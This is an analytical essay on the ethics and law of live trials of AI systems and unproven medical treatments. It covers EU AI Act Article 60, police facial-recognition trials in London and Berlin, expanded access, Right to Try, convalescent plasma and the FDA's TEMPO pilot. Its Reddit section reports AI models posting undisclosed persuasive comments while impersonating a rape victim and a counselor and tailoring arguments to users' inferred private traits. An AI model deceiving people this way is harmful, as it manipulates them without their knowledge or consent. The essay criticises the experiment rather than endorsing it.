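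The most distinctive condition is that people must be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. If a hiring tool rejects an applicant, the employer must be able to ignore the rejection and reinstate her application. The presidency changed "reversed or disregarded" in an earlier draft to "reversed and disregarded". The change matters because an employer can disregard a bad recommendation only before acting on it, and afterwards someone has to undo the result.

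If a serious incident occurs, such as a death or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, the developer must report it and immediately reduce the danger. If the developer cannot reduce the danger, it must suspend the trial until it can, or end the trial. It must also have a procedure for recalling the system. An incident therefore does not halt a trial automatically, and the developer first judges whether its own remedy is good enough. The developer is liable for any damage under ordinary European and national law, so Article 60 itself gives an injured person no new route to compensation.

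### Consent and withdrawal

Participants must give informed consent before the trial begins. The text of Article 61, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, lists what the developer must tell them:

- the nature and aims of the trial, and any "possible inconvenience";
- the conditions of the trial and how long they will take part;
- their right to refuse, or to withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it;
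- how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded;
- the trial's registration number and whom to contact.

The developer must date and document the consent and give the participant a copy. A participant who withdraws can demand that the developer delete her personal data immediately and permanently, but withdrawal does not undo what the developer has already done.

This is better than the notice in Utah's agreement with Doctronic, which did not have to explain the trial's purpose. But "inconvenience" understates the harm a high-risk system can do. A developer could arguably satisfy the list without telling a job applicant that the tool might wrongly reject her, which is the first thing a reasonable volunteer would want to know. She may also doubt that she can safely refuse when the employer is asking. The act forbids penalizing her for refusing, but she would have trouble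 proving that it had happened.

The act defines a "subject" as a person who participates in the trial. Bystanders therefore have no right to consent under Article 61, even if the system's mistakes affect them.

### What changed in 2026

The amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026, and entered into force three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They extend Article 60, which already covered the uses in Annex III, to products in Annex I, Section A, which include toys, lifts and medical devices. The extended rules have applied since August 2, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Existing laws on testing such products still apply, so the maker of an AI medical device must also follow the rules on clinical studies.

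Section B of the same annex covers cars, aircraft and, since the amendments, machinery. A new Article 60a lets each country decide whether to allow live trials of these products. Countries that allow them must adopt most of Article 60's conditions, including consent. Lawmakers left out the condition that a system's outputs can be reversed and disregarded, probably because some physical effects, such as a blow from a robot arm, can't be reversed. Still, the omission removes a protection from the trials whose harms are hardest to undo.

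The amendments also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I. Until those duties apply, a company that tests a hiring tool under Article 60 appears to face more requirements under the AI Act than one that simply sells it. Data protection and discrimination law apply to both. But a careful company has little reason to run a trial and ask applicants for consent if a competitor can sell to the same employers without a trial.

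Article 60 requires the European Commission to specify in a separate act what a testing plan must contain. The Commission appears not to have adopted that act by early December 2026. It did draft a different act, on regulatory sandboxes, and took comments on it until January, according to the European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists sandboxes among the year's priorities, but not testing plans. National regulators therefore have to judge plans without a common standard on matters such as how many errors are acceptable in a trial.

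### The exception for the police

Police may run a trial without consent if asking for it "would prevent the AI system from being tested". In that case, neither the trial nor its outcome may have "any negative effect" on the subjects, and the tester must delete their personal data afterwards. The official explanation in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141* repeats the exception but does not justify it. The presidency's 2023 paper is slightly more helpful, noting that the police might sometimes be unable to get consent from the people affected.

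Seeking consent could "prevent" a test in at least three ways. Police might be unable to reach everyone, as with a crowd outside a station. People might change their behavior if they knew about the test, which would ruin the result. Or too many people might refuse. The first is a practical obstacle similar to the one in emergency research. The third would allow police to skip consent because people object. The text does not rule out that reading, but a regulator should not accept it.

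The exception is much shorter than the American rule for emergency research.

| Condition for the emergency waiver | Counterpart in the police exception |
|---|---|
| Life-threatening situation without a satisfactory treatment | Any law-enforcement activity, even if existing methods work |
| Patient cannot consent, and no time to reach a representative | Asking for consent would prevent the test |
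| Prospect of direct benefit to participants | None |
| Reasonable risks | No negative effect on subjects at all |
| A relative's chance to object | None |
| Community consultation | None |
| Public disclosure before and after | Registration in a non-public part of the EU database |
| Approval by a review board | Approval by a regulator, possibly by silence |
| Independent data monitoring committee | Oversight by qualified staff of the developer and the police |
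| Later notice and the right to withdraw | Deletion of data, but no express duty to notify |

People tested without their consent have no right to withdraw, because under Article 60 a subject withdraws "by revoking their informed consent", and they never gave it. They may also never learn of the trial, because the public cannot see its entry in the database.

Defenders reasonably argue that some secrecy is needed, because the people police hope to detect could stay away if they knew the time and place of a test. But this does not explain why the entry must stay hidden after the test, or why police could not consult residents in general terms beforehand. The regulator for police systems must be a data protection authority or a similarly independent body, which is a real protection, but no outsider can check its work if the trial never becomes public.

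### Whether a test can have no negative effect

On paper, the ban on negative effects is stricter than the emergency rule, which lets a doctor expose an unconscious patient to a reasonable risk. Under the ban, a police force may not leave its subjects worse off in any way. The exception doesn't require a benefit because people who lose nothing don't need compensation, so it is justified only if the trial has no negative effects on them.

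Some trials can test an AI system on people who have not consented without reducing their protection. Suppose a police force wants to know whether an AI system can predict which victims of domestic violence are in most danger. It runs the system on new cases but hides the scores from officers, so the test doesn't change how they protect victims. Months later, researchers compare the scores with what happened and delete the data. If officers had seen the scores, a wrongly low one might have led them to leave a victim without help, and nobody could have reversed that.

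Facial recognition is a harder case. A live system compares the face of everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and alerts an officer when two faces are similar enough. If officers act on a wrong alert, they stop an innocent person, which is a negative effect in any ordinary sense. A correct alert can also leave its subject worse off by leading to his arrest. Police can argue that his warrant caused the arrest, not the test, but they can't make that argument when they stop an innocent person.

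The condition covers "the outcome of the testing" and does not mention expectations, so it is hard to argue that it applies only to the plan and that a test qualifies if the police reasonably expect no harm. Under the act's definition, a live trial must meet all the conditions to escape the duties that apply to a system in use. A police force that stops someone on a false match may therefore find that, legally, it was no longer running a test and those duties applied.

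The presidency's 2023 draft required police to include in the plan a "detailed analysis" of why the test would not harm anyone. The final article does not require this, but a regulator could still ask for the analysis before approving the plan. It should, because the police would then have to explain what officers would do after an alert.

Article 60 also leaves in place the act's separate ban on live facial recognition by police in public places. The ban has only narrow exceptions, such as searches for abducted people and suspects in serious crimes, so most European forces could not simply copy the British police trials. But those trials are the best evidence of what happens when officers act on the output of a system they are still testing.

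### Police trials of facial recognition in Britain

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019, at places such as the Notting Hill Carnival and a shopping center in Stratford. Its watchlists contained people it was actually looking for. It did not ask passers-by for consent and relied on its general common-law power to prevent crime. Officers put up signs and handed out leaflets, but in the first trials people had no practical way to avoid the cameras.

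Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the trials and published an independent report in 2019. They could analyze 42 matches. Staff who checked the images rejected 16 of these as not credible, and four people disappeared into the crowd before officers could reach them. Officers checked the identity of the other 22 and found that 14 of the matches were wrong and eight were correct.

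The Met preferred another figure, about one false alert for every thousand faces scanned. Both figures can be correct. Suppose a camera scans 20,000 people, ten of whom are on the watchlist. At the Met's rate, there would be about 20 false alerts. If the system also identified seven of the ten people on the watchlist, roughly three-quarters of its alerts would be wrong. The Met's figure measures the risk to a random passer-by, which was small, but officers should not have trusted an alert very much, given the share of alerts that the observers found to be wrong.

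Fussey and Murray also criticized the Met for mixing research with ordinary policing. Some officers treated avoiding the cameras as suspicious, although they had been told in briefings that this alone was not suspicious. In Romford, officers stopped a man who had covered his face and fined him £90 after an argument. On this point, the trials broke one of the oldest rules of research ethics, that people should be able to refuse to take part without penalty.

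The trials were not very good research either. The Met could not count the wanted people its system missed, because real suspects do not tell researchers where they are. Police in Berlin avoided this problem in a trial at Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018 by using volunteers. They recruited 312 for the first phase, put their faces on the watchlist and gave them transmitters, so that researchers knew when the system had missed someone. Although the organizers did not tell the volunteers everything that the transmitters recorded, and the cameras also scanned some ordinary passengers, nobody risked arrest.

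Supporters of the London approach can reasonably reply that tests on volunteers show whether the software recognizes faces, but not whether it helps police catch anyone. Testing that requires officers to look for and pursue real suspects, who won't consent. Supporters can add that the system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who don't match, and that police stop hardly anyone other than suspects.

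This reply leads to a difficulty for the European exception. A test of accuracy needs the exception, because police cannot ask thousands of passers-by for consent. It can also meet the conditions, because police can run the system on a crowd, ignore the alerts and delete the data. A test of whether the system helps to catch criminals needs the exception for the same reason, but it works only if officers act on the alerts, which will leave some of the subjects worse off.

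### British law after Bridges and Thompson

Being scanned may itself count as a negative effect. South Wales Police ran 69 trials between 2017 and 2020, and Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed their cameras had captured his face at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade. Nobody stopped him, but he sued, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favor. According to *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026), the court held that the technology had interfered with his right to privacy without an adequate legal basis, because the force's policies were too vague about whom it could put on a watchlist and where it could use the cameras. The force had also done too little to check the software for racial and gender bias.

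The court accepted that police policies could in principle be a sufficient basis for facial recognition, but it treated scanning a man who never matched anyone as an interference with his rights. If a European regulator took the same view of "any negative effect", even a test with silent alerts could fail the condition. A regulator could instead decide that a momentary scan, followed by deletion, leaves no one worse off. This reading of the police exception is more plausible, because the exception would otherwise be useless for cameras in public places. It also means the exception permits a small interference with the rights of a great many people.

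By February 2024, the Met had adopted the technology permanently and no longer called its use a trial. That month, the system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker walking past police cameras near London Bridge, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026). He convinced them of his identity with photographs of his passport, and they let him go after about 30 minutes. He said the stop left him distressed, angry and afraid of another mistake.

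This is a minor injury by the standards of medical research, but it is hard to see how anyone could say it had no negative effect, or how an officer could reverse it. The system's mistake was understandable, since brothers often look alike, and a better camera or a larger test would not have entirely removed the risk of confusing them.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court and lost in April 2026. The policy, which the Met adopted after Thompson's stop, permits the cameras only at crime hotspots or places where people have gone missing, during protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests a particular wanted person will be present. The High Court found that these limits, together with the rules on watchlists and approval by senior officers, left no room for arbitrary decisions.

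The ruling is narrow because the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a separate claim about discrimination. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether its benefits justify scanning everyone. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, stresses how much this left unanswered. The law now requires police to have clear rules for using facial recognition, but it does not require them to ask for anyone's consent.

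Ball noted in May that Parliament had not passed a law specifically about live facial recognition. The government began consulting on one in December 2025, and Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026) responded with advice on how police should use the technology. In *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Gikay argues for gradual changes, including national rules on watchlists, instead of a ban.

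Defenders can also point to results. The Met reported ten false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, far fewer than in the early trials, although eight of the ten people were Black. A six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests, including that of a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years. These results benefit the public, but it is unclear from the number of arrests how many of those people the police would have caught anyway, and the benefits mostly went to people other than those scanned. Public benefit is a legitimate argument for a policing power, but it differs from the AI Act's argument that the subjects lose nothing.

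### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In the best-known recent case, academics tested an AI system on users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, without asking for their consent, though they could easily have done so. Users of the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta".

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to write more than 1,700 comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview and posted them from accounts that appeared to belong to people. Some comments were generic. For others, a second model guessed the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the user being answered from that user's past posts, so that the first model could tailor its argument. A third group came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that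 had won deltas, which users award to comments that change their views.

The AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones, according to the researchers' draft paper. The generic comments persuaded people about 17 percent of the time and the personalized ones about 18 percent, compared with 3 percent for the forum's ordinary users. The small gap between generic and personalized comments suggests that guessing people's private characteristics, the most intrusive part of the study, made the comments little more persuasive. The comparison with humans is less certain, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human and AI writers.

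The AI posed as a rape victim in one comment, a trauma counselor in another, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement in a third. The forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers also told the model that profiled users to ignore privacy concerns because the users had given informed consent, which was false.

No regulator had granted an exemption. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. The researchers told the moderators about the project only after collecting the data, and the moderators told the forum's members in April 2025.

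The researchers' main defense was that they could not learn how AI persuades unsuspecting people if they disclosed the test, because someone who knows that she is arguing with a machine may resist it or play along. They added that malicious groups could already do the same in secret, so society needed to know how well it worked. They also said that a researcher had read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was harmless. The university at first agreed that the risks were minimal and the findings important.

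This is a serious argument, and the Belmont commission's conditions for withholding information leave some room for it. The study probably could not have answered its narrowest question without withholding information. But its risks were not clearly minimal. An invented story of rape may be harmless to most readers, but the researchers could not know who was reading, and a rape survivor might have confided in a machine. The researchers also left the forum's volunteer moderators to do most of the explaining afterwards.

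The commission's conditions also concern withholding facts from people who have agreed to take part, and the forum's users had not agreed. The researchers could have asked the moderators for permission, as researchers running an emergency trial consult a community, although that would not have replaced each user's consent. They didn't ask, and given the forum's rule, the moderators would probably have refused.

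The EU's rules would probably not have helped. Zurich is outside the EU, the AI Act exempts systems that exist only for scientific research, and a debating chatbot is not high-risk unless its purpose is to influence votes. If Article 60 had applied, it would have forbidden the study, because it makes no exception for research whose results would be spoiled by disclosure. Article 60 therefore gives a scientist with a good reason for concealment less latitude than a police force. One defense is that criminals, unlike forum users, have a motive to evade detection, but police can also do far more to the people they test on.

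Researchers also had a less intrusive way to study the question. In 2024 a team at EPFL, a Swiss university, had volunteers debate either a person or an AI model without telling them which. When the model had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters. The volunteers knew they were in a study, so the result may not fully apply to people who don't. The Reddit experiment could have reduced this uncertainty, but that is a much smaller gain than the researchers implied in their defense.

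The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, so the public gained little from the experiment.

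## Access to unproven treatments and the argument from need

When a patient gets an unapproved drug through expanded access, she and her doctor have usually requested it, whereas nobody on the Reddit forum had asked to argue with a machine. Approved treatments haven't worked for her, and she can't join a trial of the new drug, perhaps because she is too ill to qualify. Her case rests on need, as does the case for AI care where doctors are scarce.

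### How expanded access works

Stanford University's *Expanded Access Programs* summarizes the FDA's conditions for access to unapproved drugs, which are in section 312.305 of the agency's drug regulations. The patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no comparable or satisfactory alternative. The potential benefit must justify the potential risks, and those risks must be reasonable given how dangerous the disease is. Supplying the drug must not interfere with the trials that could lead to its approval.

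The condition about trials protects later patients. If anyone can have a new drug on request, few people will join a trial that offers them only an even chance of getting it, and doctors may never find out whether it works.

Expanded access takes three forms, and the FDA wants more evidence as the number of patients grows. For a single patient, a physician must judge that the drug is probably no more dangerous than the disease. For an intermediate-size group, the company needs some evidence that the dose is safe and at least a plausible reason to think the drug works. For widespread use, the company must normally be running a controlled trial, or have finished one, and be actively seeking approval. Any number above one can count as intermediate, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Let It Grow*, but the FDA may ask a company to switch to the widespread form as the group grows.

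Patients must give informed consent. A review board is involved even when only one person is treated, although in an emergency the doctor can notify the board afterwards. Doctors must report serious and unexpected side effects within 7 or 15 days. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Reporting Requirements for Single-Patient EA* notes that such reports can add to knowledge about a drug, particularly when the patient belongs to a group the trials left out.

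The FDA approved 17,806 of 17,964 single-patient requests for unapproved products in fiscal years 2019 through 2023, according to FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026). Drug companies, which have no duty to supply these products, turn patients down far more often. The FDA's review is still more than a formality, because the agency holds confidential results from other patients and trials that a doctor acting alone would not have, and it can make a company change the treatment plan before approving a request.

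### The Right to Try Act

The *Right to Try Act of 2017* (U.S. Congress, 2018) created a second route, which bypasses the FDA and the review board. A patient qualifies if she has a life-threatening condition, has exhausted the approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug. A physician must certify the last two points, and the manufacturer may not pay the physician for doing so. The drug must have completed a Phase 1 trial, the first stage of testing in people, and still be in active development.

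The patient must consent in writing, but the act lifts the FDA's rules on what she must be told first and does not replace them. It still bars companies from promoting the drug as safe or effective and from charging more than their direct costs.

The act also generally bars the FDA from using outcomes from this route to delay or refuse approval, because companies had worried that a death in a very sick patient would count against their drug. The FDA can still do so if the company asks, or if a senior official explains in writing why an outcome is critical to judging the drug's safety. Nothing prevents the agency from counting good outcomes in the drug's favor.

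A patient injured by a drug supplied in compliance with the Right to Try Act cannot sue the manufacturer. She can sue her doctor or pharmacist only for gross negligence, reckless or willful misconduct, or an intentional wrong, as the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* explains. The act also protects companies from lawsuits if they refuse to supply the drug.

Few companies have used this freedom. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 products from 2018 through 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024, and the agency didn't use outcomes from any of them when reviewing an application. Manufacturers must tell the FDA how many patients they treated, but the act doesn't require the agency to publish the number. In a survey of 238 community cancer doctors, 46 percent had tried to use expanded access and 14 percent Right to Try.

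Jeffrey Singer, a physician at the libertarian Cato Institute who supported the law, now considers it a failure in practice. He still defends the idea, and credits the campaign with making expanded access better known and pushing the FDA to simplify its application. That is a real benefit, but the FDA could have simplified the application without anyone giving up the right to sue.

The law removed an obstacle that seldom stopped anyone. Large drug companies eventually need the FDA's approval, so they have little reason to bypass the agency before then. Few of them offered their drugs even with immunity from lawsuits, which counts against the common claim that companies need immunity before they will help people in need. It doesn't refute the claim, since a company may also refuse because it has made too little of the drug.

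### The case for a right of access

Patients' advocates had earlier tried to establish access as a constitutional right. Abigail Burroughs died of cancer in 2001, aged 21, after failing to get experimental drugs that her doctor thought might help. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which joined the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns for limited government, in suing the FDA.

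Their argument started from self-defense. The law lets a person do otherwise forbidden things to save her own life, even kill an attacker. A terminally ill patient with no approved treatment left is also trying to save her life. The government, they argued, should therefore need a very strong reason to stop her from buying a drug that has passed Phase 1, if its maker is willing to sell it.

A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington accepted this in 2006 by two votes to one. The full court reversed the ruling in August 2007 by eight votes to two, holding that no right of access to experimental drugs was "deeply rooted" in American history and tradition, as FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case* (2007) reports. The judges cited a long record of drug regulation. They also rejected the comparison with self-defense, which covers only necessary force, because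 nobody can call a drug necessary to save a life before knowing whether it works. The government therefore needed only a rational reason for its policy, and the court found one in protecting patients, "including the terminally ill", from potentially unsafe drugs (quoted in Insure Reinsure). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2008, according to the docket on CertPool.

The two sides disagreed about what Phase 1 shows. The losing side's account, *Court Denies Terminally Ill Patients Access to Experimental Drugs* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2007), describes the drugs as already established to be safe. But a Phase 1 trial usually gives a drug to a few dozen people to find a dose they can tolerate. It can miss a fatal side effect that affects one patient in a hundred, and it provides little evidence of whether the drug works. Most drugs that pass Phase 1 are never approved.

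The court decided only what the Constitution requires. The alliance's ethical argument is strong for a patient who will certainly die soon, because she has little to lose and bears the danger herself. It gets weaker the more healthy years a patient could lose. It also leaves out the people who will get the same disease later and need to know whether the drug works.

### What the plasma program could not find out

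The convalescent plasma program of 2020 shows how much that omission can matter. Convalescent plasma, which comes from people who have recovered from an infection, contains antibodies that might help the sick. In April 2020, when no drug had been proven to reduce deaths from COVID-19, the FDA supported a national expanded access program led by the Mayo Clinic. By the end of August, more than 105,000 hospital patients had enrolled and about 94,000 had received plasma.

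The organizers wanted every enrolled patient to get plasma, so they had no control group and had to compare treated patients with each other. Michael Joyner of the Mayo Clinic and his colleagues examined 3,082 of them and found that about 22 percent of those given plasma rich in antibodies died within 30 days, against about 30 percent of those given plasma with few antibodies. The antibody-rich plasma might have helped, but it is also possible that the antibody-poor plasma did harm or that the two groups differed in ways the researchers had not measured.

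An earlier analysis of this kind contributed to the FDA's emergency authorization of plasma that August. The agency's head, Stephen Hahn, told the public that the treatment would have saved 35 of every 100 patients. He had mistaken a relative difference for an absolute one. The data suggested only that plasma with high antibody levels saved a few more patients in every 100 than plasma with low levels. He corrected himself the next day.

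British hospitals gave plasma almost entirely within trials. In the largest, RECOVERY, researchers randomly assigned 11,558 patients to plasma or usual care between May 2020 and January 2021. In both groups, 24 percent died within 28 days, so patients who went without plasma were no worse off on average.

If one in eight of the Americans who received plasma had joined a randomized trial instead, that trial would have been as large as RECOVERY and could have shown months earlier whether plasma worked. American trials of plasma enrolled slowly. CONTAIN, one of the larger ones, took 11 months to recruit 941 patients. Easy access to plasma outside the trials was probably one reason, although infections also rose and fell in different places at different times.

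Later research suggested that the program had also treated people too late. In an American trial of 1,181 outpatients, most of them unvaccinated, 2.9 percent of those who got antibody-rich plasma within about a week of their first symptoms were hospitalized with COVID-19, compared with 6.3 percent of the control group. The Mayo program could not have shown this, because it treated only people who were already in the hospital or at high risk of getting worse.

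The organizers had good reasons for acting as they did. Thousands of people were dying every day, many small hospitals had no staff to run a trial, and the program reached those hospitals within weeks. It also showed that plasma was fairly safe, since under 1 percent of the first 20,000 patients had serious transfusion reactions. But RECOVERY enrolled patients through a short web form in ordinary, overstretched hospitals, so randomization was possible even then. The FDA is supposed to refuse expanded access that interferes with trials, but interference is much harder to judge for a national program that everyone wants to succeed than for one patient, where it is easy.

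### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA's Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot for digital devices has similar aims to expanded access, but most of its terms are different. The agency promises selected companies that it will not enforce certain rules while Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays for care that uses their unapproved devices. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* covers high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain, depression, anxiety and several related conditions. The agency plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

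Under an FDA pilot, companies can ask the agency not to enforce its requirement for approval before sale, its rules on device studies, or its regulations on informed consent and review boards. According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, Medicare patients must still be told that their device is in the pilot and must agree to this. The pilot therefore keeps a form of consent for these patients, but it has no similar substitute for the review board.

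| | Expanded access for drugs | Right to Try | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's condition | Serious or immediately life-threatening | Life-threatening | One of the listed chronic conditions |
| Alternatives | None comparable or satisfactory | Approved treatments exhausted, no place in a trial | No such test |
| Outside check before use | FDA and a review board | None | FDA selects the company; it may not enforce review by a board |
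| Evidence afterwards | Safety reports and a summary | Annual summary; bad outcomes seldom count | Outcome data, then an application for approval |
| What the company may earn | Its costs | Its direct costs | Medicare payments for care |

*4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, lists the four companies the FDA had selected by late August 2026. Dexcom's program monitors blood sugar and offers AI-generated advice. Cadence makes software that helps clinicians adjust blood-pressure drugs, and SonderMind makes an app for depression and anxiety. Limbic comes closest to replacing a professional, with an AI voice agent that conducts 20-minute phone sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured talking treatment.

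Limbic's founder, Ross Harper, makes the argument from need in Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*, saying that there are too few therapists and that older people are underrepresented among those who get therapy. Many digital services exclude anyone without a smartphone or reliable internet, but Limbic's service works on a landline, and the company is waiving patients' share of the cost. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over. According to MedTech Dive, the service is unsuitable for people with several conditions and is available only in English, so it won't reach everyone the shortage affects.

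The FDA chose the company in the same month that it asked the public how it should assess and monitor medical devices built on generative AI (FDA, 2026). This is arguably a reason to collect data from a small, supervised group. It is also a reason to keep the review board, because an agency still deciding how to judge such devices could benefit from a second opinion.

### Applying the conditions to AI

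Business groups use the same reasoning well beyond TEMPO. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce predicts better access to care in underserved communities and warns that badly designed rules, whether too strict or too loose, could delay useful tools. The conditions for expanded access are a fair test of such claims because regulators designed them for people whose need is undisputed.

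**Serious need.** Many AI services meet this part of the test. The FDA's definition of a serious disease isn't limited to fatal illness and includes lasting conditions that substantially affect daily life. Severe depression qualifies, as does high blood pressure, which can cause a stroke if untreated. Mild acne usually does not qualify, nor does wanting to avoid a call to the doctor's office. A single exemption often covers users with and without a serious need, so a company can cite the first group to justify it while earning most of its money from the second.

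Expanded access is for patients who have no alternative because medicine does not know how to help them. Doctors know how to treat depression and renew blood-pressure pills, but some patients can't find anyone to do it at a price they can pay. Supporters of exemptions are right that a therapist with an eight-month waiting list is no alternative for someone who can't get out of bed this week. But a shortage of staff, unlike the lack of a cure, has other remedies. A state can let pharmacists renew more prescriptions, let doctors write longer ones or pay for video appointments. Whoever grants an exemption because of a shortage should have to explain why these would not work or would take too long.

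A company could also offer its AI system in an ordinary study. For devices without a significant risk, the only kind TEMPO is supposed to accept, American rules already let a company start a study with a review board's approval and without the FDA's. The pilot mainly adds the chance to sell the service to more people with less paperwork. That may be worthwhile, but patients in need could have had the device without the pilot.

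An adult who agrees to talk to Limbic's agent bears most of the risk that the therapy will be useless or make her worse, as a patient does when she chooses an unapproved drug under expanded access. This is one of the better parallels between the two, but it doesn't hold when a lender or an employer chooses the AI system and an applicant is refused. Even in health care, an error can harm other people, for instance when a drug makes a driver drowsy.

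A patient also needs to know something about a risk in order to choose it. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for their intended uses, but a patient could easily take Medicare's payment as a sign that they are. In expanded access, her own doctor usually helps her decide. Limbic, however, has set up a medical group to employ the clinicians who oversee its patients, so the clinician responsible for her care may work for the company whose product she is trying. Paying Limbic for results gives it a good reason to want her to recover, but also a reason to choose patients who are likely to recover anyway.

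TEMPO is better designed than Right to Try to produce evidence. The FDA suggests that companies propose performance goals, a statistical plan and interim reports, for instance every six months, and it expects them to apply for approval with the data they collect. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports that only three of more than 1,300 AI devices cleared by the FDA had been evaluated for their effect on patients' outcomes. Regulators could therefore learn more from a pilot that measures whether patients get better than from a normal clearance.

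However, the pilot's published terms do not require a comparison group, and the plasma program's mistake was not having one. Depression comes and goes, and people tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many would feel better three months later whatever they did. If 50 of Limbic's first 100 patients improved, nobody could tell from that number whether the AI agent had helped 40 of them or none.

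When a service cannot reach everyone at once, a fair approach is for the organizers to draw lots to decide which clinics or counties get it first, and compare them with those still waiting. Nobody would be denied an available place, and the waiting group would show what happens without the service. Expanded access usually can't do this, because a dying patient may not survive the wait.

### A patient with no doctor nearby

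The argument from need is strongest in a case like this. A ranch worker in his fifties takes a common blood-pressure drug that has worked well for him for six years. His doctor has retired, the nearest clinic is two hours away, and its next appointment is in seven weeks. He will run out of pills on Friday. Utah's chatbot can check his answers and pharmacy records and renew the prescription for a few dollars. If it isn't allowed to, he will probably go without the drug.

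For this patient, a fair comparison is between the chatbot and seven weeks of untreated high blood pressure. The chatbot might miss a new kidney problem, but without the chatbot the problem would go unnoticed too. He can't see a doctor, even if an opponent insists that he should. He also understands the service reasonably well, wants it, and bears nearly all of the risk. If the state denies him the service because of a licensing rule meant to protect patients, it should be able to explain how the rule protects him.

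The argument from need is persuasive because of facts about a particular patient, but an exemption for a whole service doesn't depend on those facts. In expanded access, somebody checks that each patient has no satisfactory alternative. Utah's chatbot is open to a man in Salt Lake City whose doctor would renew the same prescription tomorrow, and he gives up a better safeguard to save a little time. A state could limit the service to people who have no regular doctor or face a long wait, though it would have to ask more questions and would wrongly refuse some people. If it admits everyone, it needs a justification that also applies to the man in Salt Lake City, such as good evidence that the chatbot is about as safe as his doctor.

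The seller's motives also differ. Drug companies are reluctant to supply unapproved products, and the law keeps them from profiting much when they do, so sales efforts are rarely the reason a patient gets one. An AI company can serve another 10,000 customers at little extra cost and has every reason to find them. The FDA's old limits on promotion and price would be useful here. A company that invokes the ranch worker's need could accept a ban on advertising its system as proven, and a cap on what it charges until the results are in.

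His need for pills also does not support a liability shield, because he would need them just as much if he could sue over a careless renewal. With no other option, he is less able to bargain over the terms, so he depends more than the man in the city does on the protections the state leaves in place.

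## Who bears the risk

The ranch worker wants the chatbot's help, and he is the person most likely to get hurt if it makes a mistake. Few live trials match benefit and risk this closely. A trial can endanger people who chose the AI system, people on whom someone else uses it, and bystanders. Others benefit from the trial without facing any of the risk.

| | Prescription chatbot | Hiring tool | Self-driving test car |
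|---|---|---|---|
| Chose it for themselves | Patients who sign up | Usually nobody | Passengers, if there are any |
| Subjected to it by someone else | Patients whose clinic switches to it without asking | Job applicants | Employees told to supervise the car |
| Bystanders | Other drivers, if a drug makes a patient drowsy | Families who depend on an applicant's income | Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers |
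| Gain without exposure | The company and later patients | The developer and the employer | The company and later passengers |

Consent can justify a risk only to the people who choose the system, because nobody can accept a risk for someone else. A patient who drives can't consent for other drivers, and an employer can't consent for applicants. An applicant can choose for herself if the employer offers to have a person read her application instead and treats both kinds of application the same. If refusing means losing the job, her signature shows only that she knew about the tool.

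Even a willing adult's consent may not be enough to justify a research risk. Research rules around the world set no limit on the risks a consenting adult may accept, yet most review boards treat some risks as too high. Defenders of these limits often argue that an appalling injury would damage public trust in research. In *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, Segal and Wendler (2024) object that this argument works only if the public finds out, and they look for a reason that would hold even if the public never did.

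There is nothing wrong with benefiting from a trial without bearing its risks, as most people who take a tested medicine do. But the companies and officials who benefit this way usually also decide how the trial will run, and they are badly placed to judge how much risk others should accept because they don't face it themselves.

### What researchers owe to bystanders

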